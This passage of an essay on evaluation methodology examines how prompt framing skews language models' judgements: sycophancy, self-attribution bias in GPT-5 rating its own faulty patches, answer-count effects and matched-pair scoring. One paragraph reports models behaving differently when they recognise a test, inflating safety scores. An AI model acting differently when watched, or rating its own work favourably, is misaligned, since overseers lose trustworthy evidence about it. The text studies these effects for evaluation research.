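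The models no longer leaned against the user when there was no bet. Ben Natan and Tsur also gave the models only one person's answer and asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" Three of the four models said yes significantly more often to "Am I right?" So "I wrote this" might lead a model to praise the text in one prompt and judge it too harshly in another, depending on whether somebody else stands to lose.

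The order of the claims also affects the result. When the user was right, Gemini sided with the user 89 percent of the time if the user's claim came first and 99 percent if it came last. An evaluator who always put the user's claim last would mistake part of this order effect for sycophancy.

### Code attributed to other models

An experiment posted on LessWrong in 2026 varied the stated author of a flawed text more directly. The experimenter had a model generate 100 short Python programs, each with a clean version and a buggy version that differed only in the planted bug. Each clean version passed all the tests supplied with it, and each buggy version failed at least one. The results come from the 63 pairs that the experimenter or another model had checked.

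Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, reviewed code with their reasoning mode switched off and had to choose between merging it (accepting it into the project) and testing it first. In the main prompt, a test took three minutes and merging a bug lost two hours. The code stayed the same while a line naming the model that had submitted it changed. Some of the names were invented, to show the effect of a name with no reputation.

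The experimenter also translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese. The table gives Qwen's probability of merging when the prompt named nobody, and the change in percentage points when it named someone, averaged over clean and buggy code.

| Language of the instructions | Clean code, no name | Buggy code, no name | Change with an invented name | Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
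| English | 16% | 9% | +8 | +19 |
| Polish | 34% | 22% | −2 | +3 |
| Chinese | 51% | 34% | −3 | +8 |

In English, the Claude name more than doubled the average chance of merging identical code, from about 13 to 31 percent. But an invented name produced a good part of that rise, and in the other two languages invented names slightly lowered the chance. Without the invented names for comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole 19-point rise to Claude's reputation.

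The reviewers favoured different model families. Qwen favoured Anthropic's models and rated its own family last. With gpt-oss as the reviewer, naming any family made merging less likely. The drop was smallest for OpenAI's models, which are its own family, and largest, at 20 points, for "an external assistant", a label with no reputation. The experimenter also tested whether models favour those from their own country or other open-weight models, and found no consistent effect of either.

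With these figures, merging is the better choice only if the chance of a bug is below 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5 percent. A reviewer who can't tell from the code whether it is might reasonably consider the author's record. Here the record was worthless as evidence because the experimenter had assigned the names without regard to the bugs, but the reviewers couldn't have known that. They would have no such reason to trust an invented name, since it has no record behind it.

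The matched versions could show whether the names changed the reviewers' ability to spot bugs or only their readiness to test, but the results for each name average clean and buggy code together. The results without names can be separated into clean and buggy code. If a decision to test counts as reporting an error, Qwen's d′ is about 0.35 in English, 0.36 in Polish and 0.44 in Chinese, though these values are rough because they come from average probabilities instead of counted decisions. Qwen was poor at telling buggy code from clean in all three languages, and the language mostly changed how readily it accepted both. A similar calculation for each name would show whether "Claude Opus 4.6" makes Qwen miss more bugs only by making it merge more code, clean or buggy.

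### Errors in the model's own output

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared a mistake in the user's message with the same mistake in the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the mistaken answer is 3. When the user's message contained the 3, a model replied that this was incorrect. When Tsui placed the 3 in the model's reply and let it continue, the model simply ended its turn. Other items had errors in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui measures the difference as

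blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 60 percent of the user's errors and 30 percent of its own has a blind spot of 50 percent.

The blind spot for errors in their own replies averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, since the same models could correct the same errors when a user presented them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7 percent of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off, 86.8 percent with "Wait" added, and 84.3 percent with reasoning on. The blind spot was generally small in reasoning models, and sometimes negative.

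Tsui claims only that the error's place in the conversation matters. The models had not made these errors, so the result is weak evidence that they defend their own work. A model is expected to respond to a user's statement but not to a finished sentence in its own reply, so the experiment partly compares answering a claim with noticing a mistake unprompted, which is harder for models in other settings too. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, and they may have lacked the ability to catch the rest.

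Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, removed the difference in prompting by always asking for a rating. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches (small code changes meant to fix a bug) and rated their correctness. The project's own tests showed which patches worked. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

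| How the rater saw GPT-5's patch | GPT-5 as rater | Claude Sonnet 4 as rater |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 | |
| In the rater's own previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 could tell its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, so it had the necessary knowledge. It did this less well in the conversation where it had written them, mainly because it rated faulty patches higher there. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such decline when Khullar and colleagues presented GPT-5's patches as Claude's own. An evaluator who tested a model only on other models' work would therefore miss the problem.

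Telling the rater who wrote a patch had almost no effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a new conversation and told the rater that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote it. Each rater's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Replacing the statement about authorship with "objectively judge this" or "judge this fairly" also made little difference. On this evidence, "you wrote this" is a weak manipulation, and an evaluator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that models judge their own work impartially.

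The obvious remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this, on the hypothesis that the work then counts as outside input, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Khullar and colleagues' results support the proposal for code, but they are less help with errors that a model repeats whenever it is given the same problem.

### Presenting your own work as a stranger's

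The 2025 LessWrong guide *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* is for people whom a chatbot has persuaded that they have made a discovery. It recommends taking the work to a different model, with personalisation and memory off, and using a prompt that doesn't suggest the work is one's own. It warns that otherwise models will often validate the work instead of critiquing it objectively.

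This advice is sensible, and the findings on first-person opinions give it some support, but the guide doesn't test it. The recommended prompt changes much more than the stated author. It also contains questions about validity, novelty and mathematical errors, an instruction to assign probabilities to several hypotheses, and a mention of people who "have been fooled" into thinking that they are doing novel research. That mention might make a model harsher on sound work as well as unsound work. If the new model is more critical than the old one, the user can't tell whether removing the flattery is the reason.

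Attributing the work to someone the user dislikes goes further, because the model can then please the user by objecting. None of the experiments above tested this. The nearest evidence comes from *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), in which models marked university exams that two people had already graded. A short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models to an average error of at least 8 marks out of 35 on a computer vision exam, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average. On a machine learning exam from another course, the same preamble made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. Those seven had been marking too generously without it.

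So telling a model to be severe can correct its marking if it was lenient, but make its marking less accurate if it was already about right. Attributing the text to a disliked author doesn't tell the model outright how to mark, and may well have a weaker effect.

Suppose an evaluator tries three attributions on flawed arguments and clean controls, with these invented results:

| Stated author | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
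|---|---|---|
| The user | 50% | 5% |
| A stranger | 70% | 13% |
| Someone the user dislikes | 85% | 27% |

With the clean controls included, d′ is about 1.65 in every row, so the attribution changed only how readily the model objects. Without those controls, attributing the text to a disliked author would look like the best way to bring out the model's critical ability. A user with a sound argument would be five times as likely to be told it was flawed if they attributed it to someone they disliked as if they said they had written it themselves.

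### Announcing a test

The cabin-fumes prompts told Gemini it was facing a test of reasoning, but it still endorsed both versions. Two answers are weak evidence, but larger experiments haven't found a dependable benefit from such wording either.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording, at medium and high reasoning settings. They also compared prompts that praised caution with prompts that praised confidence. The table shows how many points more accurate the model was with the first wording than with the second.

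| Comparison | Runs per wording at each setting | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-like or everyday wording, arithmetic | 50 | +2 | +12 |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed" or a request for a brief answer, arithmetic | 24 | −4 | +8 |
| Exam-like heading in Urdu or casual heading in English, arithmetic | 24 | +8 | −13 |
| Exam-like or everyday wording, code repair | 19 | 0 | +5 |
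| Praise for caution or praise for confidence, arithmetic | 24 | 0 | +13 |

With 24 runs, one answer is worth about 4 points, so the changes in those rows amount to three answers at most. Even the 12 points in the first row could be chance. However, the wording clearly affected the form of the answers. In the first comparison, the exam-like prompts lengthened the model's reasoning by around 300 characters or more, and the share of replies containing only the answer fell by at least 40 points. But those prompts had asked for step-by-step working, while the everyday ones asked for the answer alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an apparent test from that of a request to show the working. An evaluator could separate them by adding "This is a test" to one of two otherwise identical prompts.

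Seo and colleagues came closer to this with "I will be evaluating your response". Accuracy with that sentence was within 2 points of accuracy with "I always trust AI expertise". But both prompts also contained the user's opinion, so the result is more about resistance to an opinion than about reasoning in general.

Threatening a model or offering it money doesn't seem to help either. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 3*, tried both on 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions and found no general improvement. Scores on single questions sometimes changed a lot, but nobody could predict which questions a given prompt would help.

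*Context Over Content* (2026) kept the judged text fixed and added one sentence to the judge's instructions about the consequences of the score. The paper predicted that warning the judge that high scores would release the judged model to millions of users would make it stricter, but the warning made it more lenient. This is evidence about leniency, since the added sentence contained nothing that could improve the judge's reasoning.

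Researchers have paid more attention to how recognising a test affects safety-related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), studies have linked unprompted remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) went beyond correlation by altering the models' internal awareness of a test, which changed how often they complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model too often remarked that it was being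 tested.

A change in how often a model refuses is not direct evidence of a change in its reasoning, because a model may refuse a task it could do. In Ahmed and colleagues' code-repair tasks, the model refused about 11 percent of the exam-like requests and none of the everyday ones. An evaluator who marks refusals as wrong answers would record a loss of ability when the model had only declined to try, so evaluators need to count refusals separately.

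## Saying how many answers are wanted and what counts as one

A prompt also affects how many items a model gives and how much detail it puts into each. A model that gives the wrong number of items or the wrong amount of detail can lose most of the marks for a correct answer. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) suspected this had happened in their own test of moral reasoning and changed the prompts to find out.

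### Rebuilding an argument

Kierans and colleagues wanted to test how well models reason about morality, whatever their moral opinions, so they had models reconstruct arguments that philosophers had made. They used three articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, on consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (by duties and rights) and virtue ethics (by character). Qwen3.7-Max extracted the arguments, and expert reviewers kept about two thirds. Each argument could supply two questions, both of which showed the model the passage. A conclusion question also gave the premises and asked for the conclusion, and a premise question did the reverse.

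One sample prompt uses a well-known argument against hedonism. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts you off from reality. Refusing isn't irrational, because things like friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The expected conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself.

Models rarely use the exact words of the answer key, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as judge and decided which of a model's claims matched a claim in the key. Let N be the number of claims the model gives, S the number in the key and D the number it gets right. Then

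precision = D ÷ N

recall = D ÷ S

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2D ÷ (N + S).

Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives the same formulas for questions whose answer is a list, such as which books Kafka wrote. Zheng and colleagues' F1 for ProcessBench is also a harmonic mean, but of two accuracies.

Suppose a model lists five conclusions, including the only expected one. Its precision is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.33. Its F1 would be 0.5 if it listed three conclusions including the expected one, and 1 if it listed only the expected one.

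Twelve models averaged between 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) over three runs. Every model did worse on conclusion questions than on premise questions, by about 0.08 on average. But models often gave three to six conclusions, which limits their score on that question to at most 0.5 even if they include the expected one.

It was reasonable for the models to give so many conclusions, because the prompt told them to "include all conclusions that are supported by the premises". The premises about the pleasure machine support several, including that hedonism is false and that a rational person can turn down pleasure. A model that listed these would be following the instruction but would lose marks for it.

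Kierans and colleagues first read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning to check whether models were refusing to engage with moral theories they disliked, and found no sign of this. They did find that, besides giving long lists, models sometimes stated a more general claim than the one in the answer key, or split a claim in two. For example, one expected conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. A model that gave one conclusion about deception and another about promises could score 0, because the judge compared each half with the whole claim and accepted neither.

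### Changing the request

They then tested several changes to the prompt on five models. The table gives each model's reported F1 scores and the changes in them. GPT-5.1's score without the passage and all the scores in the last row come from prompts that named the moral theory.

| Change | Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
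| State the number of premises | premise | 0.510 → 0.662 | 0.461 → 0.604 | 0.519 → 0.679 | 0.488 → 0.665 | |
| Ask for the single most likely conclusion | conclusion | | | | fell to 0.200 | rose to 0.667 |
| Remove the passage | conclusion | small change | small change | | rose by 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.544 → 0.679 |
| Explain what an argument is | both | | 0.463 → 0.558 | 0.552 → 0.663 | no real change | 0.586 → 0.660 |

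When a model gives one conclusion and the key contains one, F1 is either 1 or 0, so the average is the share of questions it got right. Gemini's answer matched the key only a fifth of the time. Models' recall was high when they could list several conclusions, so Gemini had probably included many of the expected ones but preferred others when it could give only one. For the pleasure machine, for example, a model might reasonably choose "hedonism is false". In FLAWS, which of Grok 4 and DeepSeek ranked higher also depended on how many answers counted.

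Another change was to explain the scoring, which can help because the best number of guesses depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives its best guess a 40 percent chance of being the expected conclusion, its second guess 30 percent and its third 10 percent. Its expected F1 is 0.4 with one guess, (0.4 + 0.3) × 2/3 ≈ 0.47 with two, and (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) × 1/2 = 0.4 with three, so it should give two. If the grader only checked whether the expected conclusion appeared somewhere, the model should give all three.

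Human examinees face the same choice. In *Response Strategies for Next-Generation NCLEX Item Types*, Babcock, Brunnert and Jimenez (2023) discuss a nursing exam in which students answering some questions aren't told how many answers are right and lose points for wrong ones. They advise students who are sure of two or more answers not to guess at others. They also recommend coaching students in these strategies so that unfamiliar scoring doesn't distort the results.

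Kierans and colleagues' explanation of the scoring also stated that each conclusion question had only one correct claim. Their paragraph on what an argument is implied the same thing by defining an argument as premises that jointly justify "one conclusion". GPT-5.1's score on conclusion questions rose above 0.8 with that paragraph, but the experiment can't show whether the definition itself helped or only the word "one".

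The scores without the passage could also have more than one explanation. Kierans and colleagues infer that models know these arguments from training and don't need the text. But a model could also work out the conclusion from the premises, which were still in the prompt. Suppose refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and refusing isn't irrational. Then something else must matter. Testing models on new arguments of the same form, which they could not have read, would help separate memory from reasoning.

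### Three explanations of a low score

A model may score badly because it can't work out the answer, because it misunderstood what the user wanted, or because the judge rejected a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5's results without the passage give a rough estimate of how much of its lost score came from extra conclusions and how much from missing ones. Its precision was 0.344 and its recall 0.797, which gives an F1 of about 0.48. The recall means that the expected conclusion was among its answers about 80 percent of the time. If it had given only that conclusion whenever it found it, its F1 would have been about 0.80. Extra conclusions therefore account for about 0.32 of the 0.52 it lost, and missing ones for about 0.20.

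Inability can explain at most the 0.20, and perhaps less, since that figure also includes any correct conclusions the judge rejected. But making several guesses gives a model more chances to hit the expected conclusion, so 80 percent recall doesn't mean Opus could identify the conclusion 80 percent of the time.

How much the judge contributed is uncertain. It agreed only moderately with a human rater (a kappa of 0.52). If each accepted 20 percent of the pairs of claims, that kappa would mean the judge rejected 38 percent of the pairs the human accepted and accepted an equal number that the human rejected, so its errors could raise scores as well as lower them. Kierans and colleagues chose the judge using answers from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, and it may be less reliable on other models' styles. The judge was also one of the five models tested, but it had the lowest of the four reported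 scores on premise questions, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that a large share of the low scores comes from format and framing. Their most striking evidence is that each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best prompt. However, they chose those prompts after seeing the results, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten prompts worked equally well and each score had a standard error of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.05 too high on average. They acknowledge the problem and call the models' best scores a ceiling.

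Their fairer comparison used one policy for every model, explaining the scoring and, for premise questions, giving the number of premises. Mean F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.58, about a seventh of the way to a perfect score, whereas the best prompts close about a third of that gap. A seventh is hard to call a large share, but a perfect score may be the wrong target, because human experts haven't been tested on these questions and might not get close to 1 either.

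Most of that rise probably came from stating the number of premises, which raised the four reported scores on premise questions by 0.16 on average. If the two kinds of question count about equally toward the overall mean, this change alone would add 0.08 to it, slightly more than the whole rise.

Format probably doesn't explain most of the gaps between models either. On premise questions, all four models improved by similar amounts when given the number of answers, and the spread between their scores went from 0.058 to 0.075. On conclusion questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.73 under the common policy, while the others scored between 0.44 and 0.52.

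### Is the number of premises part of the answer?

Stating the number of premises seems merely to clarify the task if an argument can be divided in more than one way. The first premise of the argument about deception includes the claims that not all values reduce to something like pleasure and that false belief is bad in itself. The answer key treats this as one premise of three, but a careful model could count it as two. A single annotator built the key, and another might have divided the same argument into four. Specifying "exactly three premises" shows how finely this annotator divided the argument, which has nothing to do with moral reasoning.

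But the number can also help a model decide which claims to leave out. Suppose a model lists six premises, including all three in the key. Its F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 3) = 0.67. If it learns that there are three and picks three of its six at random, it will get 1.5 right on average and its F1 will fall to 0.5. Its F1 will rise only if it picks more than two of the needed premises on average, which requires telling them from the rest. So if the models had been listing too many premises, their higher scores suggest that they could already tell which ones mattered, or could merge the ones they had split.

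Stating the number of correct answers reveals more when the possible answers are fixed in advance. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with several correct options, such as which kinds of abuse an online post contains. A question with six options and at least two right answers has 57 possible answers. If the model is told that three are right, only 20 remain. On average, three models chose exactly the right set for 33.0 percent of questions by default and 54.0 percent when the prompt gave the number. The share of their choices that were correct fell only slightly, from 84.6 to 83.3 percent. They had mostly been choosing too few options, and they chose more when given the number. Someone labeling abusive posts isn't told how many labels apply, so the 33.0 percent is the better guide to how well a model would do that job.

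Xu and colleagues also tried giving the average number of correct options over the whole test, and the score fell to 27.3 percent. A general idea of how many to choose didn't help; the models had to be given the number for each question. The same comparison would be informative for moral arguments. If "arguments in this set usually have about three premises" raised scores as much as the exact number did, the models had mainly lacked guidance on how finely to divide an argument. If only the exact number helped, it would be supplying part of the answer.

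Designers of exams for people already treat questions that state the number of correct options as a different task from questions that don't. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, lists the two types separately. A question can also ask for a set number of answers without revealing how many correct ones exist. One question in NIST's *QA List Task*, a test for search systems, asks for four American cities with a Shubert theatre. The document collection contained at least four, but there could have been more. Similarly, an evaluator could ask for the two most important premises of every argument, however many the answer key contains.

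### Revealing a question in stages

Multiple-choice options also show a model what an answer should look like. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) tested models in two stages. In the first, a model was given only the question and wrote a free-form answer. In the second, a model was given that answer and the options, but not the question, and picked the option that fitted best. The second-stage model, which Yan and colleagues call the projector, could be the same as the first or a different one. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark.

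| Model | Question and options together | Stages, model picks its own option | Stages, GPT-4o picks the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 30.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41.4 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.0 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 47.5 |

The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 37.4 points to 21.2 when each model picked its own option, and to 12.1 when GPT-4o picked for all of them. Yan and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice tests exaggerate the differences in models' ability to solve problems.

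That is partly right. Llama's 20.7 percent is below the 25 percent it would get by guessing among four options, so something other than a lack of knowledge was lowering its score. Yan and colleagues report that many of its answers were in a form their software couldn't read, which never happened with the stages. At the other end, Phi-4 seems to have relied on the options. On an easier science test, it answered one question correctly by comparing them, but without them it wrote that the nucleus isn't part of the atom. Eliminating wrong options is a real skill, but it is of little use in answering an open question.

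The smaller gap with GPT-4o is less convincing because GPT-4o may sometimes recognise the right option itself, though it was told only to match the answer it received. That would help the weakest models most and make all six models look alike. Yan and colleagues gave six other projectors explanations written by human experts, and the projectors picked the right option at least 95.5 percent of the time. This shows that a projector can follow a correct explanation, but not that it will stick to a wrong one. A better check would be to give the projector irrelevant text in place of an answer. If it still picked the right option more than a quarter of the time, it would be answering the question itself. A stronger projector also doesn't always bring the models closer together. On a larger set of GPQA questions, the gap was 17.9 points with GPT-4o as projector and 15.2 with Phi-4.

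Removing the options doesn't always change which model looks best. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports significant changes in several models' rankings. But in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models ranked in the same order with and without options on 850 pairs of answers to questions about the news, although they were less accurate without them.

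How much a change of format matters can vary greatly from one question to another. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems six medical cases, each once with answer options and once without. When the options were removed, 16 of the 42 verdicts changed, ten from fail to pass and six from pass to fail. Six of those ten came from a single case about the neck, which one system passed with options and all seven passed without them.

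Sharma and colleagues take the 16 changes as proof that format matters because the confidence interval for the share that changed, 25 to 53 percent, excludes zero. But a share can't be negative, and some verdicts would probably change if the systems answered the same question again in the same format. The grading also differed, since a system given options had to pick the right one and reason soundly, while a system without them had to propose acceptable care. The neck case is hard to attribute to chance, but the other ten changes, four in one direction and six in the other, could be mostly ordinary variation between runs. Testing each system twice on each case in the same format would show how much variation to expect.

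## Testing one inference with matched pairs of texts

An evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and change the text. A *matched pair* is two texts that are identical except for the feature under test, so if a model judges them differently, the difference is due to either that feature or chance. In a *conclusion swap*, both texts give the same evidence but draw conflicting conclusions from it. The cabin-fumes exchange was an attempt at a conclusion swap, but nobody had established which conclusion the evidence favoured.

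### Building the pairs

The figures on injured crew and passengers may fit both kinds of exposure, so a proper test needs other evidence. An invented passage could run like this:

- An airline followed 4,000 crew members for ten years. Brain injuries affected 6 percent of those who flew the most hours, 3 percent of those who flew half as many and 1.5 percent of those who flew a quarter as many.
- Crew who had been aboard during a burst of fumes were injured no more often than colleagues with the same hours who had not.

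One version ends "These figures favour chronic over acute exposure as the cause", and the other swaps "chronic" and "acute". The first finding would not be enough by itself, because people who fly more are also exposed to more bursts of fumes. The second finding provides the evidence against acute exposure. The word "favour" also matters, because a conclusion that the figures are "consistent with" one kind of exposure could be sound in both versions.

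Several experts should then read the evidence without either conclusion and say which kind of exposure it favours. The evaluator keeps only the passages on which they agree. The checks on *Tampered ML*, a collection of experimental designs with planted flaws, show why the experts should give their opinion before they learn the intended answer. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs of original and tampered designs. The reviewers first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. They picked the original in 123 pairs and the tampered design in 73, and couldn't decide in 14. After reading an explanation of the planted flaw, they accepted the pair as valid in 46 of the 73 cases where they had preferred the tampered design.

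Some of those reviewers had probably overlooked a real flaw, but others may have deferred to the official explanation. The estimate that 86 percent of the pairs are valid is based on the later verdicts, so it may be somewhat high. The first choices are not a fair measure of human ability, because the sample contained many pairs that strong models had failed, and the researchers asked for them mainly to make reviewers engage with the designs.

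Language models could check the pairs more cheaply than people, but this can bias the test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) concerns pairs of sentences in which only one is meant to be grammatical. Native speakers don't always agree with the intended answer, so someone has to check it. If the checking models tend to prefer the same sentences as the tested models, they will keep the pairs that the tested models get right and discard others that people would have accepted.

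Selecting for difficulty has the opposite problem, because an evaluator who keeps only hard pairs will also collect more of the disputed ones. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders. Among the pairs their reviewers saw, 93 percent of those that at least two of the three strongest models had solved were valid, compared with only 66 percent of those that all three had failed.

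A single body of evidence isn't enough, because a model might accept "chronic" just because it has read more about repeated exposure. The evaluator can write a second passage in which injuries are concentrated among crew who were aboard during a burst and, among everyone else, don't rise with hours flown. Combining each passage with each conclusion gives four texts:

| Evidence | "Favours chronic" | "Favours acute" |
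|---|---|---|
| Injuries rise with hours; bursts make no difference | sound | flawed |
| Injuries follow bursts; hours make no difference | flawed | sound |

Every passage and every conclusion now appears once in a sound text and once in a flawed one. A model that always accepts "chronic" gets the first row entirely right and the second entirely wrong.

Each text goes into a new conversation with the same question, such as "Does the conclusion follow from the evidence given? Begin with yes or no, then explain." The prompt doesn't mention a test, an author or a swap. The required verdict prevents the model from answering with general praise, and the explanation lets a grader see whether the model used the finding about bursts of fumes. The question directs the model to the inference, so it is at level 2 of the graded hints described earlier.

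### Scoring the pairs

An invented result shows why the evaluator should score pairs as well as single texts. The last column shows how often each pattern would occur if a model answered by tossing a coin.

| Correct conclusion | Rival conclusion | Pairs out of 100 | With a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | 80 | 25 |
| accepted | rejected | 15 | 25 |
| rejected | accepted | 5 | 25 |
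| rejected | rejected | 0 | 25 |

The model accepts 95 of the 100 correct conclusions and rejects 15 of the 100 rival ones, so 110 of its 200 verdicts are correct. This 55 percent accuracy is slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the model judges both members correctly in only 15 percent of pairs, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

That doesn't mean the model's reasoning is worse than chance, because a coin flip would reject half of all texts and this model rejects only a tenth. A model that accepted 90 percent of texts at random would judge both members correctly in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of pairs, and get both wrong in another 9 percent. The invented model got both right in 15 pairs and both wrong in 5. If its verdicts were unrelated to the evidence, the 20 pairs in which they differed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would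 happen only about 4 percent of the time. So the evidence probably did affect some verdicts. The five reversed pairs also suggest that about five of the 15 successes were luck and around ten were due to the evidence.

In the terms used earlier, the hit rate is 15 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The model distinguishes the texts poorly and has a strong bias against objecting.

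In the 80 pairs where the model accepted both conclusions, it may have failed to work out what each kind of exposure predicts, detected the problem and approved anyway, or checked only that the conclusion was on the same subject as the evidence. To narrow this down, the evaluator can ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. If the model rates the sound version 90 and the flawed version 70, it can tell them apart but sets a low standard for "yes". Equal ratings would suggest that it detects no difference, though a coarse scale could hide a small one.

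If a model rejects both versions, the reason may be something they share, such as a lack of exposure measurements, and the model's explanation would normally show this. If it accepts only the rival conclusion, it may have misread the evidence or relied on its own beliefs about the illness. When several models accept only the rival conclusion for the same pair, the evaluator should also check whether the experts were wrong.

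Models accept too many unsound texts when they judge them one at a time. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), 12 models rated research proposals and, on average, classed 74.0 percent of the unsound ones as sound. A more aggressive prompt cut that to 19.9 percent, but the models then recognised only 36.1 percent of the sound proposals.

The number of pairs limits how precise these scores are. With 100 pairs, a score of 15 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 23 percent.

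### Judging both versions together

An evaluator could put both versions in one prompt and ask which conclusion the evidence supports better. This makes the task easier because the model can't approve both versions and can compare them to find where they differ.

Ruling out double approval raises the score even if the model reasons no better. If the model picks whichever text seems less suspicious, signal detection theory predicts that

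P(correct choice) = Φ(d′ ÷ √2),

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. With a d′ of 0.6, the prediction is about 67 percent. The invented model would therefore go from 55 percent of separate verdicts to 67 percent of choices. An evaluator who saw only those two figures might think that the comparison had helped the model reason.

Ebadian and colleagues avoided this problem by having models rate each design from 0 to 100. For each of 1,000 pairs, a model rated the original and the tampered design separately, three times each, and succeeded if the original got the higher average. A tie counted as half a success. The model's threshold for calling a design sound doesn't affect this score, and guessing would score 50 percent, as it would for a single choice between two designs. Every model did worse with separate ratings than with side-by-side choices,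 by 4 to 19 points. Opus 5 had the best score with separate ratings, 68.8 percent, but it gets 86 to 88 percent of single side-by-side choices right over the whole collection.

Much of the drop probably comes from having to find the flaw. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the edit changes 2 percent of it, or some 20 words. Those words stand out when the two versions are side by side. When the model rates each version separately, it has to find them and also decide how much they should lower the overall score. A model's success on a pair with one method only weakly predicted its success on the same pair with the other, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.26.

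Judging the two texts separately should hurt performance less when only the conclusion has been swapped, because the question already points to the conclusion. But a user normally submits only one argument, so an evaluator needs separate verdicts to predict how a model will treat it.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) seems to favour separate judgement for a different reason. In its experiments, adding a distracting feature such as an assertive tone flipped 35 percent of side-by-side preferences and 9 percent of separate scores. This is compatible with Ebadian and colleagues' results, because seeing texts side by side draws attention to any difference between them, which helps a judge notice a flaw but also lets tone sway the judgement. Separate scores may also flip less because two texts can receive the same score, which hides a slight preference.

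The order of the two texts also affects side-by-side judgements. On *Tampered ML*, Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66 percent of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It was right in just one order for 47 percent of pairs and wrong in both for about 10 percent. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort the model's view of what the original should look like.

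Opus 4.6 had also written the planted flaws, so a model can produce a flaw on request and still not reliably recognise it when choosing between designs.

### The same flaws in two tasks

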